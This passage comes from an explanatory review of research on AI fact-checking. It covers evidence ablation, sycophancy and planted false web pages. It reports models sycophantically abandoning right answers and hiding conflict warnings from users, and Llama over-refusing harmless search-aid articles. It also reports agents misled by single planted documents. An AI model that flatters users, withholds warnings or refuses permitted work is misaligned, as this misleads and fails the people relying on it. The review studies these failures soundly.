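| Climate-FEVER | 75 | 74 | 80 | 37 |
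| Check-COVID | 66 | 71 | 69 | 45 |

By the fourth round, end-state retention was above 92% for every model on SciFact and Check-COVID. It was lowest on FEVER, at 78% for GPT-4o mini and 68% for Llama. Ideal offset ranged from 63% for Llama on FEVER to 96% for Qwen on Climate-FEVER.

Deng and colleagues conclude that these models rely more on what they learned in training than on the evidence, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. Every model except Llama lost more than half its accuracy after the first deletion, so the cited sentences usually mattered. Some models may also have kept their verdicts because the remaining sentences could still support the claim. An article on Queen, for example, might mention London several times. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate memory from leftover evidence. Still, GPT-4o mini kept 22% of its original accuracy on FEVER after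 four rounds of deletions, and memory probably explains much of that.

Immediate sensitivity also shows how strongly a verdict suggests that the pages contain the evidence. If each deletion really removed the support, GPT-4o mini gave the correct verdict on FEVER 87% of the time when the support was present and 39% of the time when it was absent. The likelihood ratio is 87 ÷ 39, or about 2.2, so a user who was 50% sure that the pages contained the evidence should become only 69% sure after seeing the verdict. The claim may well be true in both cases, but opening the page is a much better way to check whether it supports the claim than relying on a "supported" verdict.

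### Training a model to abstain

Deng and colleagues' training method, Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning (REAL), shows the model each claim twice. With all the sentences in place, the correct response is the verdict and the evidence for it. With the evidence removed, the correct response is "not enough information". Training reduces the sum of two penalties:

−log P(correct verdict and evidence, given all the sentences) − log P(not enough information, given the remaining sentences)

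The sum is small only if the model gives a high probability to the right response in both cases.

The method depends on removing all the evidence. If one supporting sentence remains, REAL teaches the model to abstain when it should answer. The researchers therefore had three other models look for supporting sentences that the dataset's creators had not marked, and added those that most of the models chose.

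They trained Llama 3.1 8B on FEVER and tested it on all four collections. For comparison, they trained another copy in the ordinary way, with the evidence always present.

| Claims | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, REAL | Immediate sensitivity, ordinary training | Immediate sensitivity, REAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96% | 96% | 11% | 99% |
| SciFact | 90% | 89% | 10% | 92% |
| Climate-FEVER | 84% | 75% | 4% | 96% |
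| Check-COVID | 88% | 89% | 9% | 93% |

Ordinary training made Llama far more accurate than before on FEVER, where it had scored 83%, but cut its immediate sensitivity from 44% to 11%. A developer who measured only accuracy would have missed that drop. With REAL, the model was about as accurate on three of the collections and almost always abstained when the evidence was removed. On climate claims, that came with a drop of nearly 10 points in accuracy.

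The comparison somewhat favours REAL. The researchers left "not enough information" claims out of the data, so ordinary training included no examples of abstaining. The ordinarily trained model's low sensitivity may partly reflect this gap rather than reliance on memory. The test also closely resembles REAL's training task. The results on science and pandemic claims are more impressive, because the model had trained only on general knowledge from Wikipedia.

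REAL trains a model to rely on its evidence, but not to judge whether that evidence is true. Deng and colleagues did not test it with false sentences as evidence, and a model that has learned to ignore its memory might well accept them.

### When keeping the verdict is a fault

In this test, a model fails if it says that Queen is a British band after the sentence that proves it is removed. But someone who only wants to know about Queen would be better off with that answer, so whether it is a mistake depends on what the user is asking.

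When an editor asks whether a footnote supports a sentence, the model should judge the footnote. A true sentence can have a useless footnote, and the model should then abstain, however well it remembers the fact. The same applies when a lawyer asks whether a contract contains a clause, or when a user who has already heard the model's answer from memory wants a second source.

Suppose a parent asks whether a medicine is safe for a child, and the search finds only a shop's product page. The model may have learned standard medical advice in training that would help, and abstaining would withhold it. The risk is that the model gives this advice with a link to the shop, making the page look like the source.

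A single label can't meet all these people's needs. A better answer would state separately that the pages don't settle the question and that the model's training points to a particular verdict. The user could then decide whether to count what the model remembers from training as new evidence. Neither PAVE nor Deng and colleagues' test rewards such an answer, because both score one verdict per claim.

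### A prior that shapes the search

A model's prior can also influence which evidence it sees. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) distinguishes bias in how a model interprets evidence from bias in which evidence it chooses to test. PAVE and the test by Deng and colleagues can detect only bias in interpretation, because the researchers supplied the evidence.

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, studied the search step in HerO, an open fact-checking system. Before HerO searches, a language model writes several imaginary fact-checking articles about the claim, and HerO then looks for real text that resembles them. If the model treats the claim as false, its articles will probably debunk it, and the search will favour pages that do the same.

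The researchers deliberately amplified this effect. For each of 500 claims, they asked Llama 3.1 8B for several articles supporting the claim, several refuting it and several giving both sides. One claim was that Sean Connery had written to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. When asked to support it, the model wrote that a biography of Jobs had revealed Apple's approach to Connery, but when asked to refute it, the model called the story a popular myth.

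Roughly half the evidence depended on the stance of the imaginary articles. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of documents two searches shared by the number either had found. The overlap was 0.42 between the supporting and refuting searches and 0.56 between the refuting and balanced ones.

The verdicts changed much less. HerO's normal version marked 28.4% of claims as supported. The supporting articles raised this to 32.4%, while the refuting and balanced articles moved no category by more than 0.8 points. Bakke and Heggelund suggest that the system may focus on a few key pieces of evidence, or that the different documents may have contained much the same information.

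The study's other experiment gives some evidence against a third possibility, that the model's prior decided the verdicts whichever documents it read. When Llama judged the claims from memory, it answered "not enough evidence" for 47% of them, compared with 2.4% for the full system. The two sets of verdicts matched on just 31% of claims. The retrieved evidence, or the different instructions that came with it, must have changed many verdicts.

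Individual verdicts may also have changed even though the overall mix was stable. If ten claims move from "supported" to "refuted" and ten others move the other way, the percentages stay the same. For one false claim about hospice fraud, the normal system found too little evidence, the supporting search found conflicting evidence, and the other two searches led to the correct verdict, "refuted".

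The experiment also revealed an unintended bias. Llama refused to write at least one supporting article for 94 of the 500 claims (18.8%), including the claim that 5G causes COVID-19, but refused to write a refuting one for only 2. Refusing to write propaganda is sensible in a chatbot, but here the articles were only a search aid, so the refusals make the search for evidence in favour of controversial claims less thorough, even when those claims are true.

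### What newer models do with contradicting text

Tests suggest that newer models often follow a document too readily. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 factual questions, such as who directed a particular film. When a false sentence came just before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%.

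The models followed the false sentence less often when they had already answered. In another version of the test, where the model gave its own answer before reading that a new source disagreed, Claude followed the false sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. All five models followed it less often on well-known facts than on obscure ones. Llama 4 Maverick followed it 85% of the time on the most obscure subjects and 54% on the most popular.

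The instructions mattered even more. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer only from the document, they followed it almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed the document between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. The very high rates with no instruction may therefore partly reflect a reasonable guess about what the user wanted. Someone who writes that a film's director is David Nutter and then asks who directed it may want the name repeated.

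In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) used harder questions and more realistic documents. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. For their own set of documents, they chose 86 questions on health, psychology and economics that every model already answered correctly at least 80% of the time. They then generated documents that argued for a wrong answer, in the style of a social media post, an encyclopedia article or a research paper.

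On multiple-choice questions, the models adopted the document's wrong answer more often than they kept their own right one. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the wrong answer least often. The models did better on FaithEval, an older test whose false claims are easier to spot. Across the multiple-choice tests, only about a third of responses told the user that the document conflicted with what the model had learned. Models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer.

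Gemini and the two Chinese models sometimes noted the conflict in their reasoning (the text a model writes before its answer) but left it out of the answer. Many chat tools hide the reasoning, so users of those tools would not have seen the warning.

The researchers also asked the models to use the documents in practical tasks. For example, one document recommended the wrong emergency procedure for a stab wound to the chest, and the models were asked to add that procedure to a hospital's treatment protocol. Sonnet 5 tended to refuse such requests, while GPT-5.4 tended to carry them out and correct the error. All five models warned less often as the false documents became more plausible. Nearly every response flagged the least plausible documents, but only about a quarter flagged the most plausible ones, which users are least likely to question.

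Both studies gave the models only one source and did not let them search, so the results do not show how often an AI check on the open web would fail. With several sources, the prior may count for more. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that models changed their answers less often when they had already seen evidence on both sides. They also changed them less often when the evidence confirming their prior came first.

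The order of search results can also change a model's verdict. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* placed documents for a right and a wrong answer on the same results page and swapped their positions. The questions were about invented people and events, so the models had no prior beliefs about the answers. Putting the wrong document first made nine of ten models more likely to adopt the wrong answer, by 8 to 66 percentage points. The increase was 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 never chose the wrong answer in the 58 trials in which it opened the right document after seeing the wrong one listed first. When it didn't open the right document, it chose the wrong answer 43% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 trials in which the wrong one was listed first, but still chose the wrong answer in 69% of them.

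### When the pages are false

A model that always follows its evidence is easy to correct but also easy to fool. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) measured how easily a single page can fool a model. They built four artificial internets with 15,476 articles about invented people and organizations, then asked models questions that they could answer only by searching. GPT-5 answered 65.1% correctly. When the researchers placed one false article at the top of the first search results, its accuracy fell to 18.2%. The accuracy of people who took the same kind of test fell only from 98% to 93%.

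The models could have found the right answer, since several articles supported it, while the false article usually stood alone and cited studies that appeared nowhere else. The models had up to 100 rounds of searching and reading, but they rarely searched more when sources disagreed, and they remained highly confident in their wrong answers. GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models. The test also deliberately removed the protection that a good prior might give, so it shows what can happen with a new or obscure claim that the model knows little about.

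Longer research doesn't necessarily help. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested agents that search repeatedly and write a full report. The agents never adopted the false conclusions without a misleading document, but a single one led them to adopt those conclusions 54.7% of the time on average.

A planted page can mislead a model even when it is true. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave search agents documents that correctly answered a slightly different question. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by up to 17.3. Chatbots made a similar error on the news questions where they reported a true figure for the wrong thing. Checking that a source is accurate would not catch this error, because the model applies an accurate source to the wrong claim.

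A strong prior can protect a user from all of these pages, but it will also reject a page that reports something new and true. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, show mathematically why no fixed preference works everywhere. They score a system by subtracting its percentage of wrong answers from its percentage of right ones, with no points for abstaining. If π is the share of cases in which the retrieved text is right, the score of any fixed rule is:

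score = π × (score when the text is right) + (1 − π) × (score when the text is wrong)

In tests with a Qwen model, systems that followed the retrieved text scored between 64 and 72 when the text was right and between −57 and −74 when it was wrong. Suppose one such system scores 70 and −65, while a more cautious system that relies on its memory scores 40 and −10. If 90% of the retrieved text is right, the first system averages 56.5 points and the second averages 35. If only half is right, the first averages 2.5 and the second averages 15. Their averages are equal when about 65% of the text is right.

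A tool should therefore follow its sources closely on topics with reliable pages and rely more on its prior where planted or careless pages are common. Pham Van and Tran built a system with an adjustable setting, π, for the expected share of correct texts. With the Qwen model it scored 45.3, compared with 29.4 for the best alternative, but they had set π to the true share. Nobody knows that share for an ordinary web search, and a propagandist can lower it for a particular claim. The advantage also disappeared on questions where the model had no useful knowledge.

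One step in their system may be easier to copy. On questions the Qwen model could answer from memory, it was right only 8.2% of the time after reading a false text, even though the instructions allowed it to use its own knowledge. The researchers then had it note, before answering, which facts in the text its knowledge confirmed or contradicted. A complete system that used these notes and weighed both sources was right 67.0% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from 12.0% to 32.2%. A user could try something similar by asking a chatbot for its answer from memory before it searches, then asking which pages contradict that answer and why they should be believed.

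## How the user's stated opinion changes the verdict

A user who adds "I think the answer is X" can mislead a model just as a false document can, even though the document looks like evidence and the opinion contains none. This sycophancy differs from the narrow search effect because a stated opinion can change the verdict even if the tool finds the same pages or never searches.

### How often an opinion changes a factual answer

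In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 downloadable models on 42,608 quiz and science questions, each with one short, checkable answer. They asked every question first without a user opinion, then with a right or wrong one, worded in 21 ways. Averaged over nine topics, a wrong opinion made the models abandon 19.5% of their right answers, and a right opinion corrected 52.8% of their wrong ones.

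The models therefore responded more to right opinions than to wrong ones, perhaps because they could recognise some answers they had failed to recall. The Margin from the PAVE test, with the user's opinion in place of a document, is 0.528 + 0.805 − 1 = 0.33. Agreement from these models is some evidence that the user is right, but weaker evidence than if they had kept all their right answers.

The wording of the opinion mattered too. "I am not very sure" persuaded the models least, whether the opinion was right or wrong. The most persuasive wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which cut accuracy from 57% to 28% when X was wrong. Seo and colleagues caution that "we" may lead the model to continue a story instead of judging a claim. Attributing the wrong answer to an expert cut accuracy by 16 percentage points. Users claiming expertise themselves or pressuring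 the model made almost no difference.

Larger models kept their right answers more reliably, but they were no better at correcting their own errors. Wrong opinions overturned roughly a quarter of right answers on questions about people, the arts and sport, compared with 13% on history questions.

### Objections to an answer

Users also reveal an opinion when they object to a verdict. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such objections on three models from 2024, ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models answered mathematics problems and medical questions, and the researchers challenged each answer at four levels of strength. The first level was a plain contradiction, and the others successively added a claim of expertise, an argument and a made-up citation.

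The answer changed from wrong to right in 43.52% of cases and from right to wrong in 14.66%. Fanous and colleagues count both as sycophancy, which gives their headline rate of 58.19%. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a different test, objects that this puts giving in to pressure and accepting a valid correction under one label. The objection is fair, since three-quarters of the changes improved the answer. The 14.66% is also a share of all cases, including those in which the model started out wrong, so the model abandoned more than 14.66% of its initially right answers.

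About three-quarters of the harmful changes (1,719 of 2,250) were on medical questions. Citation-style objections produced the highest rate of right-to-wrong changes. A user who pastes in a reference from a dubious website could have the same effect without meaning to mislead.

The models changed their answers more often when the objection came before they had answered (61.75%) than when it came afterwards (56.52%). That difference appeared only in mathematics, so it weakly supports a general rule that users should hold back their doubts until they see a verdict.

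### Telling sycophancy from persuasion

A checker should change its verdict when given a good argument. Sycophancy is a fault because the model changes its verdict more than the user's evidence justifies. A test that counts only changed answers can't distinguish sycophancy from a justified change.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested how models' answers changed depending on who made a claim. It used multiple-choice questions that two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) could answer correctly, and added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option. The models switched to that option far more often when the endorsement came from an apparently credible source, such as a textbook, than when it was the user's own belief. When a professor and the user backed different wrong answers, models that changed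 their answer sided with the professor more often than with the user.

But the models also followed the user's own opinion more often than one the user quoted from a friend or stranger. That extra deference is harder to justify, since neither opinion came with evidence.

The researchers then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, which made little difference. Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy has less to do with pleasing the user than with giving an unsupported claim too much weight. But the result doesn't rule out approval as the original cause, because a habit that a model learned by pleasing people could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

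The next comparison included questions the models had got wrong, paired with suggestions of the right answer, so that changing an answer was correct half the time.

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 was much harder to mislead, but also much harder to correct. Similarly, instructions against sycophancy made models less willing to accept suggestions from credible sources as well as from users. When the researchers set 1,000 parameters that supported sycophancy to zero in two small models, the models gave in to users less but also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources. A model can therefore have a low sycophancy score because it resists correction, even when the correction is valid.

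Training may be able to teach models to resist pressure from a user while still following the evidence. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) rewarded models separately for resisting pressure and for staying faithful to the evidence supplied. Sycophancy fell by up to 17 points on a test in which the user suggests an answer, a form of pressure absent from the training.

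### Asking instead of telling

The simplest remedy is to keep the opinion out of the question. In *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined how much this helps. They started with 40 yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements, some plain and others beginning with phrases such as "I believe" or "I am convinced". They gave all 440 prompts, including the original questions, ten times each to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

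Two models graded every answer from 0 to 15 for sycophancy, including flattery, excessive agreement and avoiding disagreement. Answers to questions scored close to zero, and answers to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Sycophancy was higher for convictions than for beliefs, and higher for beliefs than for plain statements. It was also higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes".

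Part of the gap between questions and statements comes from the scoring, because a neutral question contains no opinion for the model to agree with or avoid contradicting. The tests of remedies are more informative because they all began with statements. The table shows the estimated effects on the study's statistical scale, where a lower number means less sycophancy.

| What happened to the user's statement | Sycophancy |
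|---|---|
| The model only repeated it before answering | 1.13 |
| The model also had an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The model turned it into a question, then answered | 0.16 |
| A second model turned it into a question and passed on only that | −0.55 |

The last method worked best, probably because the answering model never received the opinion. Users can do the rewriting themselves. The UK AI Security Institute advises asking "Is X true?" instead of writing "I believe X is true". However, its researchers chose topics without a single right answer, and it says factual prompts still need testing. Seo and colleagues' results suggest that the advice holds for facts too, since their models were more accurate when given no opinion than when given a wrong one. But leaving out a correct opinion removes a chance to correct the model.

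Even if the user leaves their opinion out of the question, the model may still have access to it. ChatGPT's saved memories, for example, may include what the user thinks. None of these experiments tested whether a remembered opinion changes a verdict.

Even when the question is neutral, a model can show truth-bias, a tendency to believe statements regardless of whether they are true. A 2025 study collected 4,800 truth judgements from eight models. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the average truth-bias rate was 59.3% for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and 71.0% for the others, though the gap was inconsistent between models. A checker with this bias labels too many false claims "true", which lowers the likelihood ratio of a "true" verdict even if the user has expressed no view.

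Some phrasings make models contradict the user instead. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten downloadable models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but the models said yes less often when X was false. The difference was 28 points with "believe" and 49 with "am certain". With "seriously doubt", the models said yes 14 points more often when X was false.

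The models often checked whether X was true instead of answering the question about the user. Telling them not to fact-check raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over four ways of expressing belief. Nguyen and Salim treat this as distinct from sycophancy, because the model overrides what the user has said. The mistake is rather reassuring for someone who wants a claim checked. A confident tone also does not always produce agreement, since the models contradicted false beliefs more when the wording was "am certain" than when it was "believe".

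### Why models learn to agree

The usual explanation is training on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to write answers that the second model scores highly. Earlier research found that people and these second models often prefer a well-written answer that agrees with the user, so agreement can earn a high score even when the user is wrong. Dubois and colleagues also cite a mathematical proof that this kind of training amplifies sycophancy when answers that endorse the user's beliefs tend to earn higher scores.

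Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the explanation on three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The table shows how often each copy gave up a right answer on a version of SycEval.

| Model | After learning from general text | After training on example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
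| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

On these factual questions, all three models yielded to the user's opinion most often before they were trained to follow instructions or match people's preferences. The figures for that stage, in the first column, are the least reliable because these early models often write incoherent answers. Preference training then lowered the rate of yielding for two models and raised it by 3.3 points for the third.

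The pattern was different for social sycophancy, which includes reassuring users and avoiding direct criticism. Tülu 3's score rose from 47.5% to 74.5% after training on example answers and was almost unchanged, at 73.7%, after preference training. Across three tests and three models, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

These results make human approval a less convincing explanation for these three models, but they don't rule it out. Larger models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers, and the small models may have learned a tendency to agree with users from those answers. Yang and colleagues could not trace that influence because the companies behind the larger models don't publish their training methods in detail.

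### What an echoing checker's agreement is worth

Whatever its cause, sycophancy makes a checker's agreement weaker evidence that a claim is true. Suppose the user is 60% sure that vitamin K helps eczema, and the checker normally judges 90% of claims correctly. When the user states this opinion, the checker repeats it half the time and judges the claim with its usual accuracy the other half.

If the claim is true, the checker agrees in the half of cases where it echoes the user and in 90% of the rest: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. If the claim is false, it agrees in all the echoed cases and in 10% of the rest: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.95 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.7, compared with 9 for a checker that never echoes the user. The user's odds rise from 1.5 to about 2.6, so their confidence should rise from 60% to 72%, instead of to 93%.

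Of 1,000 such claims, 600 would be true and 400 false. The checker would agree with 570 of the true claims and 220 of the false ones, so 72% of the 790 claims it agreed with would be true.

Even a little echoing does a lot of damage.

| Share of answers that echo the user | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Confidence after agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 | 93% |
| 10% | 4.8 | 88% |
| 25% | 2.8 | 81% |
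| 50% | 1.7 | 72% |
| 75% | 1.3 | 65% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 60% |

Echoing does not weaken a verdict that disagrees with the user. The half-echoing checker returns "false" for 5% of true claims and 45% of false ones. That ratio, one ninth, is the same for a checker that never echoes, so the user's confidence should fall to 14% in both cases. A verdict that contradicts the user's opinion is therefore much stronger evidence than one that confirms it, though users may be tempted to treat confirmation as the stronger evidence.

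Seo and colleagues' models yielded to the user's opinion more readily on harder questions, where users most need a check. The 50% figure is an illustration, and the rate for a particular tool, topic and wording could be much higher or lower.

### How false confidence can grow

One check produces one error at most, but a conversation gives the user's opinion many chances to come back as apparent evidence. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model of this process. Their simulated user applies Bayes' rule perfectly and starts out 50% sure of a claim, such as that vaccines are safe, which is in fact true. Each round has four steps:

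1. The user states an opinion. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time and says the opposite 30% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π, it picks whatever best supports the user's stated opinion, and invents a fact if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
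4. The user updates their belief, on the assumption that the chatbot picked a true fact at random.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how many users ever became 99% sure of the falsehood. With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), almost none did. The rate was already significantly higher at π = 0.1, and it reached 50% at π = 1, when every reply was sycophantic.

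Each fact is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. A user who starts at even odds needs 12 more facts for the falsehood than against it to become 99% sure of it, because 99% certainty requires odds of 99 to 1 and 1.5¹² is about 130. An agreeable chatbot can supply these facts over a long conversation, and each one makes the user more likely to state the false opinion again.

Stopping a chatbot from inventing facts helps, but it does not solve the problem. Suppose a chatbot always tells the truth but reports a fact that suits the user whenever it has one. If the user wrongly doubts vaccines, the chance that at least one of its two facts supports the doubt is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%. An impartial chatbot would report such a fact 40% of the time. If the doubt were correct, the agreeable chatbot would find a supporting fact 84% of the time. Its agreement therefore has a likelihood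 ratio of 0.84 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.3, but the user treats it as 1.5, the ratio for an impartial chatbot.

The user also gives too little weight to disagreement. This chatbot reports an unwelcome fact only when it has no welcome one, so an unwelcome fact should divide the odds that the doubt is correct by 2.25 (0.36 ÷ 0.16), but the user again applies 1.5. If the user weighted the chatbot's facts correctly, they would on average move the user towards the truth, but with the user's weights they strengthen the doubt.

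The user's error thus comes mostly from the fourth step, where the user assumes that the facts are a fair sample. Chandra and colleagues simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and who estimated π as they went along. Far fewer of these users became sure of the falsehood, but the rate was still higher than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values, the chatbot agreed so often that users grew suspicious. If the chatbot never invented anything, its bias was harder to detect, and the rate stayed higher than with an impartial chatbot from π = 0.2 upwards.

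Probability theory limits how often these informed users can go wrong. Someone whose 99% confidence is justified is mistaken about one time in 100. So at most about 1% of conversations can end with the informed user nearly certain of the falsehood, averaged over all the chatbots that user considers possible. The much higher rates come from users who reason perfectly from mistaken beliefs about the chatbot.

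The feedback between the user's opinion and the chatbot's replies also matters. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled fewer unsuspecting users than a sycophantic one did. The simulated users had no other source of information for 100 rounds, whereas a real user could check other sources.

Chandra and colleagues, citing SycEval, suggest that π is about 50% to 70% for leading chatbots. That is probably too high, because the SycEval rates include all the cases in which a model corrected a wrong answer.

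Experiments with people have found smaller effects. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people used a chatbot to help work out the rule behind number sequences. Those who used GPT with its default behaviour became an average of 5.4 points more confident over three rounds, though individual changes varied widely. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that AI advice improved average accuracy on questions with an objective answer and made people's choices more alike. With a more sycophantic version, choices still became more alike, but by less. Asking a chatbot for advice can lead to a spiral of false confidence, but that does not seem to be the usual result.

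### Personal advice and factual checks

The best-known evidence of harm from sycophancy concerns personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied people who consulted chatbots about conflicts with others. Those who received sycophantic advice became less willing to repair the relationship and more convinced that they were in the right.

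These results don't transfer directly to factual checks. A chatbot asked about a quarrel usually has only the user's account, but it can look for clinical trials when checking a claim about eczema. The causes may also differ, since Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that factual and social sycophancy share a mechanism in the models they examined.

Sycophancy rates also vary a great deal by subject. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's analysis of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% about spirituality. In Dubois and colleagues' experiment, medical topics drew less sycophancy than hobbies or relationships. A rate measured on quarrels could therefore overstate sycophancy on medical claims.

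Sharma, Liao and Xiao found in their search experiment that users failed to notice agreement with their views, and this finding may carry over better. Some checks are also partly personal. Someone who asks whether the vitamin K cream they just bought works for eczema wants a fact and perhaps some reassurance about the purchase, and a sycophantic chatbot may offer only the reassurance.

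## What a second check adds

Someone who doubts a chatbot's verdict on vitamin K and eczema can ask the same chatbot again, ask a different one or use a search engine. If the second verdict contradicts the first, at least one of them is wrong. If they agree, how much the second check adds depends on whether the two checks tend to be wrong about the same claims.

When two independent checkers, each right 90% of the time, both return "true", their joint likelihood ratio is 9 × 9 = 81.

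Suppose the second checker repeats the first one's answer 60% of the time and judges the claim independently the other 40%. After a first verdict of "true", it will also return "true" for 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 96% of true claims and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 64% of false ones. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of only 0.96 ÷ 0.64 = 1.5, so the ratio for both verdicts together is 9 × 1.5 = 13.5. The table shows the effect on a user who began 60% sure and was 93% sure after the first verdict.

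| How often the second checker repeats the first | Ratio added by its agreement | Joint ratio | User's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 | 81 | 99% |
| 30% | 2.5 | 23 | 97% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 13.5 | 95% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 9.8 | 94% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 9 | 93% |

Neither checker has to copy the other for this to happen. Two models that learned the same misconception will both accept it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

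share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers each have a 10% error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both accept 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4% of false claims, compared with 1% for independent checkers. At the same correlation, both accept 86.4% of true claims, so they are again 13.5 times as likely to both accept a true claim as a false one (86.4 ÷ 6.4).

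When the second checker disagrees with the first, its verdict is as informative as a fully independent check. The second checker in this example contradicts the first only when it judges the claim for itself, so a "false" after a "true" still divides the odds by 9 and returns the user to 60%. Disagreements are less frequent, though, occurring for about 7% of claims instead of 18%.

### Asking the same model again

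Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Repeating the question can reveal an occasional error. In Willison's example of the misleading photograph, Google's AI Mode was usually right, so a user who asked several times would probably have seen that the wrong answer was unusual.

Repetition doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family by asking a model each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. That answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, only slightly below the 52% error rate across all cases. These figures imply that GPT-4.1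 was only about 1.2 times as likely to be this consistent when it was right as when it was wrong.

Some of the consistency came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the content of GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same on only 56% of them. A few questions may also have had faulty answer keys, and GPT-4.1 is an old model. In a small follow-up with newer Claude models, consistent answers were wrong 20% of the time for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7. Repeating a question can therefore be more useful with some models than others, but users can't easily tell which.

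Asking "Are you sure?" in the same conversation signals doubt. *Certainty robustness* (2026), which tested models on 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, argues that a reliable model should change its answer only if the first one was wrong. According to Digital Journal, Gemini 3 Pro mostly kept its right answers and corrected some wrong ones, while GPT-5.2 was more likely to change its answers and sometimes abandoned right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often kept its original answer. A changed answer can therefore mean that the model found a mistake or that it was swayed by the user's doubt, and an unchanged one may only reflect a tendency to keep the first answer.

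Asking again some days later can add more, because new information may have appeared online. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found that some chatbots corrected their answers after it published a fact-check, often citing its article, while others still gave wrong answers. The new evidence in these corrections came from Full Fact, so a user who had already read its article should not count the chatbot's correction as a second source.

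### Asking for the evidence on both sides

Caulfield concluded from a very small test that "Are you sure?" is a bad follow-up. Caulfield's *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal* instead recommends pasting in the claim, largely ignoring the answer, and then asking for the evidence for and against the claim.

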